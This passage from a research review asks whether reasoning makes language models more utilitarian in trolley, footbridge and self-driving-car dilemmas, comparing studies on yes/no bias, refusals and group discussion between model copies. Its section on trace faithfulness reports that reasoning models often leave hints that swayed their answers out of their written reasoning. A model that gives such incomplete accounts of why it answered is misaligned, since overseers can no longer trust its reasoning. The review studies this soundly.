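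The shift is also small in absolute terms. Each model answered 27 cases under each of ten prompts, most of which named an ethical outlook to follow. A shift of seven points is about 19 of those 270 replies, or two of 27 if the figures cover only the neutral prompt. With only one reply per case and prompt, some of the shift could be ordinary variation between runs. Every case asks about a lever, so the study can't show whether reasoning makes a model more willing to push someone.

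### Which group should the car hit?

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) has the largest relevant set of car dilemmas. It tested 52 models on cases based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. The groups differ in features such as number, age, sex and species, and the models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Most models judged 10,000 or 50,000 cases each, but o1 judged only 5,000 because of the cost.

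The measure, the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), estimates how much one feature of a group changes the chance that the model saves it, averaged over the other features, which vary at random. For group size, the AMCE is the chance that the model saves the larger group minus the chance that it saves the smaller one.

For example, if a model saves the larger group in 85 of 100 cases and the smaller group in the other 15, the AMCE is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. In general, if p is the share of cases in which the model saves the larger group, the AMCE is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A model that ignores group size scores 0, one that always saves more people scores 1, and one that always saves fewer scores −1.

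| | AMCE for saving more people | Larger group saved (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 to 0.7 | 80% to 85% |
| PaLM 2 | −0.3 | 35% |
| Gemini models | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70% to 90% |
| GPT-4 | Above 0.9 | Over 95% |
| GPT-4o | About 0.7 | About 85% |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | Similar to GPT-4o |
| o1-mini | About 1.0 | Nearly 100% |

On these figures, o1-mini looks like the model that Pfeffer and colleagues described, since it almost always chose to save more people. But o1, the larger reasoning model from the same family, responded much like GPT-4o, which suggests that training a model to reason doesn't generally strengthen the preference for saving more people. GPT-4, which isn't a reasoning model, came close to o1-mini's score, so reasoning isn't necessary for a strong preference.

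bin Ahmad and Takemoto attribute o1-mini's unusual pattern to its size. The contrast with o1 fits that, and GPT-4o mini also differed from the rest of its family, but GPT-4 was a large model and had almost the same preference for numbers as o1-mini. Details of each model's training could matter as much as size. Ordinary updates sometimes changed models' preferences far more than the gap of about 0.3 between GPT-4o and o1-mini. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured the car's passengers over pedestrians (0.7 on the same scale), and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. Neither is a reasoning model.

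This weakens the case for a general "utilitarian turn". Pfeffer and colleagues tested o1-mini, not o1, so they may have picked the model in the family whose answers depend most on how many people would be saved. Their results on the switch dilemma would then be evidence about o1-mini more than about reasoning.

The car results don't show how a model would answer the footbridge dilemma, because in the car dilemmas someone dies either way and the car never has to use anyone's body to save the others. A model can strongly prefer saving more people and still almost always refuse to push someone. GPT-4o saved the larger group about 85% of the time in the car dilemmas, but it never said yes when Pfeffer and colleagues asked it 1,000 times whether to push the man.

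The labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" may also have influenced the car results, since Oh and Demberg found that many of GPT models' preferences depended on these labels.

### Attitudes to harm and to helping strangers

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, asked fifteen models directly about moral principles. The models rated their agreement with each of the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average ratings with those of 282 people from an earlier study.

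Because models are sensitive to the order of answer options, the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and averaged the results. Each model rated the nine original statements ten times with each version, giving 540 answers. The researchers also wrote 90 new statements with help from GPT-4 and three experts on utilitarianism. Nine models rated these, and their average ratings were mostly close to those for the original statements.

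The main result is that most models strongly reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence. No major moral theory fits this pattern, since utilitarians accept both. A selection of the scores is more mixed.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
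| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

The rejection of harm is common across models. Of the 11 models that answered these statements consistently, nine scored significantly below people, and only one, Yi 6B, scored significantly above them. The endorsement of beneficence comes mainly from smaller models. GPT-4 matched the human average almost exactly, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell below it.

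All 15 models reasoned step by step before giving a rating, though none is a reasoning model. So writing out reasons isn't enough to make a model endorse instrumental harm, but without direct answers for comparison, we can't tell whether it raised the ratings, lowered them or had no effect. In experiments by Capraro and colleagues, telling people to rely on reason or intuition changed only their ratings of instrumental harm. Having models rate the same statements with reasoning off and on would test whether reasoning has the same effect on them.

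### Copies of a model in discussion

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found a more consistent shift when models talked to each other. They tested six models, including two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model wrote a detailed argument about a dilemma, then rated how acceptable the decision was from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to reach a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

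Groups of models rated the harm as more acceptable than models did alone in personal dilemmas, where the agent harms someone directly, but not in impersonal ones such as the switch. Across all the models, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. For example, if half of a model's solo ratings of a dilemma were above 4, about 64% would be above 4 after discussion.

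This isn't evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, because the solo models also wrote an argument before giving a rating, as a step-by-step prompt would require. Unlike the solo models, the models in groups read other copies' opinions, were told to agree, and produced far more text. To separate these causes, researchers could have a single model write six rounds of argument alone, or have copies discuss the case without aiming for consensus.

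One published discussion looks more like two people politely talking each other into something than like a calculation of consequences. An enemy doctor will experiment fatally on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The first copy rates handing over a child as 2 and the second copy gives it a 3. They praise each other's points, and the ratings climb to 4, 5 and 6, although the later messages add few new arguments. In its private reflection, the first copy settles on 7. (The case is also an easier one than the footbridge for a deontologist to accept, because the child whom the parent hands over would die anyway.)

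The effect of discussion was not distinctly larger or smaller in the reasoning models. It was largest for Gemma 3, an ordinary model, at 1.65 on the log-odds scale, followed by Qwen3 at 1.23. QwQ is the most useful case because Samway and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-32B as its closest ordinary counterpart. The two had almost identical effects, 0.69 and 0.68. Training to reason seems not to have changed the effect of discussion in this pair, but the comparison doesn't show whether QwQ was more utilitarian to begin with.

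The reason groups accept more harm is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that discussion increased impartial beneficence overall, but their per-model results table seems to show the opposite. If its signs mean the same thing throughout, groups endorsed more instrumental harm in five of the six models, while impartial beneficence fell significantly in three and rose significantly in none. Groups would then be more tolerant of harm but no more impartial, so Kahane would not call the change a move towards utilitarianism.

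The results with scenarios from the CNI model don't explain the shift either. Over all the models, groups became more favourable only to actions that both do the most good and respect the relevant norm, which can't account for a greater willingness to break a norm against harming someone. By contrast, a recent study cited in the paper attributes the whole shift in human groups to greater sensitivity to consequences.

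### The direction of each result

Only the comparisons in the first four rows bear on reasoning or training to reason, and none of them includes a push.

| Study | Models | Dilemmas | Comparison | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | Car dilemmas, unequal groups | Reasoning model and ordinary model told to reason | Larger group saved 2 points more often |
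| Samway and colleagues | Two Llama models and their distilled versions | Car dilemmas, unequal groups | Same as above | Larger group saved 25 and 29 points more often |
| *Pull or Not to Pull?* | Qwen and Gemini | 27 lever cases, many without a sacrifice | With and without reasoning | Lever pulled 7 points more often |
| bin Ahmad and Takemoto | o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o | Moral Machine car cases | Reasoning models and ordinary model | o1 similar to GPT-4o, o1-mini more focused on numbers |
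| Marjanović and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Defining Issues Test and four value conflicts | English and Chinese, with earlier GPT-4 scores | Doesn't measure willingness to sacrifice |
| Marraffini and colleagues | 15 ordinary models | Statements about harm and beneficence | Models and people | Most models less tolerant of harm than people |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Six models, two of them reasoning models | Personal dilemmas | Group discussion and solo reasoning | Groups more accepting of harm |

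## Why might reasoning change a model's verdict?

There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one could be true. If reasoning weakens a model's bias towards the word "no", yes answers could rise sharply without any change in what the model favours. Training on problems with checkable answers best fits the one clear footbridge result, in which two reasoning models accepted pushing one person to save others and two ordinary models didn't.

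### Counting lives is easier to write out

Pfeffer and colleagues ask whether smarter models favour counting lives because personal rights are "harder to operationalize". The argument for pushing the man off the footbridge fits on one line, since five deaths are worse than one. Arguing against it requires explaining what right he has, why that right outweighs five lives, and why diverting the trolley with a switch is different. If a model writes down the number of deaths early in its reasoning, that text makes it more likely to approve of pushing him.

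If this is the cause, any written reasoning should have the effect, even in a model that nobody trained to reason, and the reasons should become more about consequences. With step-by-step prompting, models did save the larger group more often, but the reasons they wrote before choosing were more deontological. (Some of those reasons said that everyone counts equally, which supports counting lives, so the result is less damaging than it looks.)

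Models also seem able to state moral constraints easily. In one of Madur's published replies, GPT-5.5 approved of pulling the lever partly because the worker "is not being used as a means in the same direct way" as in other trolley cases. That short clause expresses most of the principle of double effect, although GPT-5.5 labelled the answer utilitarian.

*Same prompt, different morals*, an article in The Decoder, describes a benchmark of ethical dilemmas in which priming models with rule-based ethics made them much more sceptical of arguments from consequences. Priming them to focus on consequences had a weaker effect. This is only weak evidence about whether models find it easier to count lives than to apply rules. If they did, one might expect priming towards consequences to have the stronger effect, but models that already lean that way have less room to move further.

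### Training rewards calculation and definite answers

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. This training rewards a correct calculation but not a reply such as "it depends". Samway and colleagues suggest that it makes models better at numerical trade-offs.

If this explanation is right, the shift comes from training models to reason, so prompting an ordinary model to reason shouldn't reproduce it, and some of it should remain when a reasoning model answers directly. The evidence on models' reasons fits this explanation, because training to reason made those reasons more consequentialist in five of six pairs, whereas step-by-step prompting made them less consequentialist.

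Training without checkable answers can also make models choose to save the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues found that training on preferences between replies, which are mostly a matter of taste, tended to have this effect. In Instella 3B, for example, the share of choices that saved the larger group rose from 50% to 62%.

The other half of the explanation, that training favours definite replies, doesn't imply more yes answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, provides a way to see why. He tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, with about 1.35 million requests in total. To measure a model's *stance* without a yes-or-no question, he had it rate both courses of action on numerical scales. The stance, θ, runs from −1 (follow the moral rule) to +1 (break it for the greater good). If the wording has no effect, the chance that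 the model endorses breaking the rule is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/s)),

where s measures indecision. A model with a small s turns even a weak leaning into a nearly certain answer. In a check on an open-weight model, s was about 0.3 and reasoning halved it.

Suppose a model leans slightly towards pulling the lever (θ = 0.2) and slightly against pushing someone (θ = −0.2), and reasoning lowers s from 0.3 to 0.15.

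| | Yes before | Yes after |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 79% |
| Footbridge | 34% | 21% |

Greater decisiveness would make a model give its favoured answer more often, widening the gap between its answers to the lever and the push. This could help explain why o1-mini nearly always said yes to the lever. But unless reasoning models already favoured the push, only a pull towards calculation could explain why they accepted it more often.

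Models may no longer need reasoning to give a definite answer. Huang let models, with reasoning on or off, state a decision in their own words, and two judge models both identified a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies.

### Reasoning changes refusals

Safety training may make a model refuse a question about killing before it has considered what kind of question it is. With time to reason, the model might recognize a thought experiment and answer. Reasoning might also lead a model to refuse a question it would otherwise have answered, because it notices that answering would mean recommending violence.

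If reasoning changes only whether the model answers, the split between yes and no among its clear answers should stay the same, unless the refusals had mostly replaced one of the two. Reasoning should also have no effect with any wording that produces no refusals.

Refusals could explain part of the switch result, because GPT-4o often avoided answering the original prompt but always said yes when the prompt told the story. They can't explain the gap in the footbridge case. When Himmelreich told that story, none of the three models refused to answer, yet o3-mini usually accepted the push and the two ordinary models never did.

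One objection is that refusing might itself be a moral stance, perhaps a sophisticated one. Himmelreich's best reply is that GPT-4o's refusal rate changed within days, but a moral commitment that comes from the model's weights shouldn't change while the weights stay fixed.

Refusals also have different triggers. Huang analysed two dilemmas about veterinary medicine separately because some companies' models refused to answer them. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes declined, saying that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then asked them to pick an option anyway. Reasoning may well make this disclaimer less common without changing restrictions on violent content, so it would help to count the two kinds of refusal separately.

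### Models recall the textbook answer

Madur warns that models may be repeating textbook answers, and has no clean way to separate memory from reasoning. But Madur argues that memory is less likely to explain agreement on contested cases like the footbridge, because the literature has no single answer to memorize.

Reasoning could let the model recall what philosophers usually say about a case, or it could help the model work through the case independently and depart from the usual answer. Either way, reasoning should have a different effect on the model's verdict in a famous case than in a disguised one with the same structure.

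Himmelreich's comparison between naming a case and describing it comes closest to a test. Merely naming the trolley problem didn't produce a stable textbook answer from GPT-4o, which split its clear answers between yes and no. On the footbridge, both ordinary models said no almost every time whether he named the case or described it, as they would if they were repeating the most common verdict. The reasoning models moved away from that verdict when they had the story in front of them. So recall might explain the ordinary models' steady "no", but it is a poor explanation for the reasoning models' "yes". (A story with a trolley, a bridge and a large man is about as recognizable as the name, so describing the case does little to rule out memory.)

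*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* took some of its cases from studies still under review, which models are less likely to have seen. Reasoning also changed answers to a set of newly written prompts, which included the dog and the e-book reader. Memory of trolley cases can't easily explain those changes, but the prompts involve no sacrifice.

To test whether reasoning changes the verdict by drawing on a model's memory of the footbridge case, researchers would need a case with the same structure but different details. For example, a dock worker could stop a loose barge from hitting five swimmers by knocking a colleague into the mooring cable. Researchers would then give both cases to the same model with reasoning off and on. If reasoning raised the share of answers approving the sacrifice from 10% to 40% on the footbridge case but only from 10% to 12% on the barge case, the model's memory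 of the footbridge case would probably be involved. Equal rises on both cases would be evidence against that explanation.

### Reasoning weakens a bias towards inaction or "no"

In the usual question, "yes" means both acting and accepting the sacrifice. A model that tends to recommend inaction or answer "no" will therefore look deontological. If reasoning weakens that tendency, the model will look more utilitarian.

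*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found both habits in four studies. The first three compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and the fourth tested where the biases come from.

| Study | People | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285, representative of the US | 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good | Models favoured inaction more than people did in the moral dilemmas |
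| 2 | 474 | Dilemmas reworded so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings | Same bias, and most models also leaned towards "no" |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts | Both biases again |
| 4 | None | Three versions of Llama 3.1 | Only the chatbot version showed strong biases |

In the Reddit cases, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether the question asked about doing something or not doing it. The gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The article reports that the models also favored inaction in questions about helping others, choosing the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

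According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the last study compared Llama 3.1 before any fine-tuning, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. This makes it more likely that the biases came from chatbot training than from moral views in internet text, though the study compared only one family of models.

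Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, also found that they leaned towards the word "no", whether it signalled agreement or disagreement. In English, when yes and no replaced the neutral options A and B, models chose "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen B, depending on the model.

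Huang's method can separate this lean from the model's stance. It uses two questions about the same dilemma, one in which "yes" accepts the sacrifice and one in which "no" does. The shares of answers that accept the sacrifice are p₊ and p₋, respectively.

1. The stance is z = p₊ + p₋ − 1, because a pull towards either word cancels out.
2. The bias is b = p₊ − p₋, which is negative if the model leans towards "no".
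3. Adding the two equations gives p₊ = (1 + z + b) / 2, the yes rate that an ordinary trolley study would report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had an average bias of −0.91, the largest in Huang's study. With reasoning on, the bias shrank by 0.70. A model with no leaning either way (z = 0) and a bias of −0.91 would answer yes to the ordinary question 4.5% of the time. Shrinking the bias to −0.21 would raise that to 39.5%, without any change in the model's stance. This increase of 35 percentage points is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini on the footbridge.

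The same formulas give a rough estimate for GPT-4o on the switch case. With the original prompt, 14 of its 31 clear answers favoured pulling the lever. When Himmelreich reversed the question, so that "no" meant pulling, 55 of 56 did. With p₊ at 0.45 and p₋ at 0.98, the stance is +0.43 in favour of pulling and the bias is −0.53 towards "no". This bias is a little surprising, because Cheung, Maier and Lieder named GPT-4o as the one model without a "no" bias in an earlier version of their paper. The estimate leaves out many non-answers, and the reversed prompt also spelled out what each answer meant, which may have contributed to the change. Still, some of the original gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini in the switch case may have come from GPT-4o's bias towards the word "no".

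Reasoning doesn't reliably remove these biases, though. An apparent preference for a word can partly reflect a preference for whichever option the prompt prints first or last. Huang also found a preference for the affirmative verdict, whatever word or letter expresses it. The table shows how each bias changed between the least and most reasoning tested. Positive numbers mean a bias towards "yes", the option printed first, or the affirmative verdict.

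| Model | Bias | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Printed position | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Overall yes–no gap | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Affirmative verdict | +0.42 | +0.22 |

Sonnet 4.6's bias towards a particular word persisted, but its position bias did not. GPT-5.4 mini's gap rose to +0.19 at a middle setting, then fell again. Some settings also produced hardly any reasoning to test. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

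GPT-5.6 Luna's bias favours saying yes. An undecided model with the same bias would give the affirmative verdict 71% of the time with the least reasoning and 61% with the most. This explanation predicts that reasoning will raise the yes rate in models biased towards "no" and lower it in models biased towards "yes". None of the other explanations predicts this, and a study could test it by asking every trolley question in both directions.

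Maximum reasoning changed Claude Opus 5's stance by only 0.06, on a scale two points wide, and made its ratings more consistent. Evidence from one model is limited, but it fits the idea that reasoning changes how a model answers more than what it favours.

The footbridge gap is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o mini said yes 92% of the time when asked whether the push is permissible, so it had no general aversion to saying yes. But Himmelreich didn't try a reversed question on the footbridge, so a bias against recommending action could still account for some of the gap. Step-by-step prompting did weaken such a bias in the deer dilemma and its companion dilemmas.

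### Does the trace show what produced the verdict?

A model's reasoning trace might include a count of the dead, a textbook citation or a mention of a content policy. These details help explain the verdict only if the trace is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what actually led to the answer.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. They then looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which shows that the hint influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

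These were mostly factual questions, and a model might have reason to leave out a planted hint. A trolley verdict may depend more on the considerations stated in the trace. But a trace would probably omit several of the influences described above. For example, printing "No" before "Yes" made o3 say no to the push more often, and a trace is unlikely to give the printing order as a reason for the verdict.

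Samway and colleagues found that, across models, the reasons written before a choice were more closely related to the choice than the reasons written afterwards. They take this as a sign that reasoning before a choice is more faithful, but acknowledge that it can't show the reasoning caused the choice. A model that had in effect already settled on an answer could write reasoning that leads up to it, and the correlation would look the same.

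Madur's word-matching check is even weaker. It misses traces that paraphrase the words it looks for, as Claude's usually did, for instance by writing about respect for a person's autonomy. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models largely avoid moral language in their reasoning, which may be why only 91 of GPT-5.5's 200 traces contained any of the words. The check also compares full reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen with summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic. Madur calls it a sanity check and doesn't treat a mismatch as proof that a label is wrong.

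A better method is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues cut Qwen's reasoning short, and its choices between an animal and an object shifted. This shows that the later text had an effect, but not that the text gave a complete account of how the model chose. In the footbridge case, a researcher could delete the sentence that counts the lives, let the model continue, and compare its verdicts with those it gives when another sentence of the same length is deleted instead.

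### Is it like human deliberation?

The analogy with people has some merit. Models learn to reason partly from text in which people argue about right and wrong, so their reasoning probably has something in common with ours. Some of the results are also similar. People who looked for reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, and models that reasoned before choosing cited more deontological reasons.

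Huang's results also resemble the hybrid model that Bago and De Neys proposed for people, in which deliberation is more likely to change an answer if two intuitions are close in strength. The wording of a question had little effect when a model had a strong stance on a dilemma, but a large effect when it was nearly undecided. We can describe both patterns as a contest between considerations without mentioning emotion, so the analogy might be useful to someone who only wants to predict which verdicts are easy to change.

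But a similar shift in verdicts doesn't show a similar process. In Greene's dual-process model, deliberation overrides an emotional response, and nobody has demonstrated a counterpart to that response in a language model. A model's direct answer may not be an intuition either, because the model was trained on philosophy books, among much else, and its answer may already contain the results of other people's deliberation. Turning off a model's reasoning also differs from putting a person under mental load or time pressure, which interferes with their normal thinking, because developers often train a model specifically to answer with its reasoning off.

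The models' biases are another reason for caution. In the Reddit cases, changing the direction of the question moved people's answers by less than five points and the models' answers by up to 34. Reasoning might make a model say yes more often by reducing this bias, which people hardly have. The yes rate would then rise as Greene predicts for people, but not because the model had overridden an emotion.

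Greene's model also assumes that people have responses before the experimenter asks for them. Himmelreich says his data can't rule out the possibility that language models have no such disposition and construct an answer to fit each prompt. In Huang's study, the models' ratings, yes-or-no answers and free-text decisions agreed, which is some evidence against the most extreme version of that view, at least for the models he tested.

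To support the analogy properly, researchers would need to find a signal inside a model with public weights that is strong when the model considers pushing the man and weak when it considers pulling the lever. They would then need to show that suppressing this signal makes direct answers more utilitarian, and that reasoning weakens it in the same way. Even then, the reasoned verdict wouldn't necessarily be better. Pfeffer and colleagues cite the philosopher Frances Kamm, who similarly argues that a person's judgment isn't morally inferior just because the more emotional areas of the brain were active when they made it.
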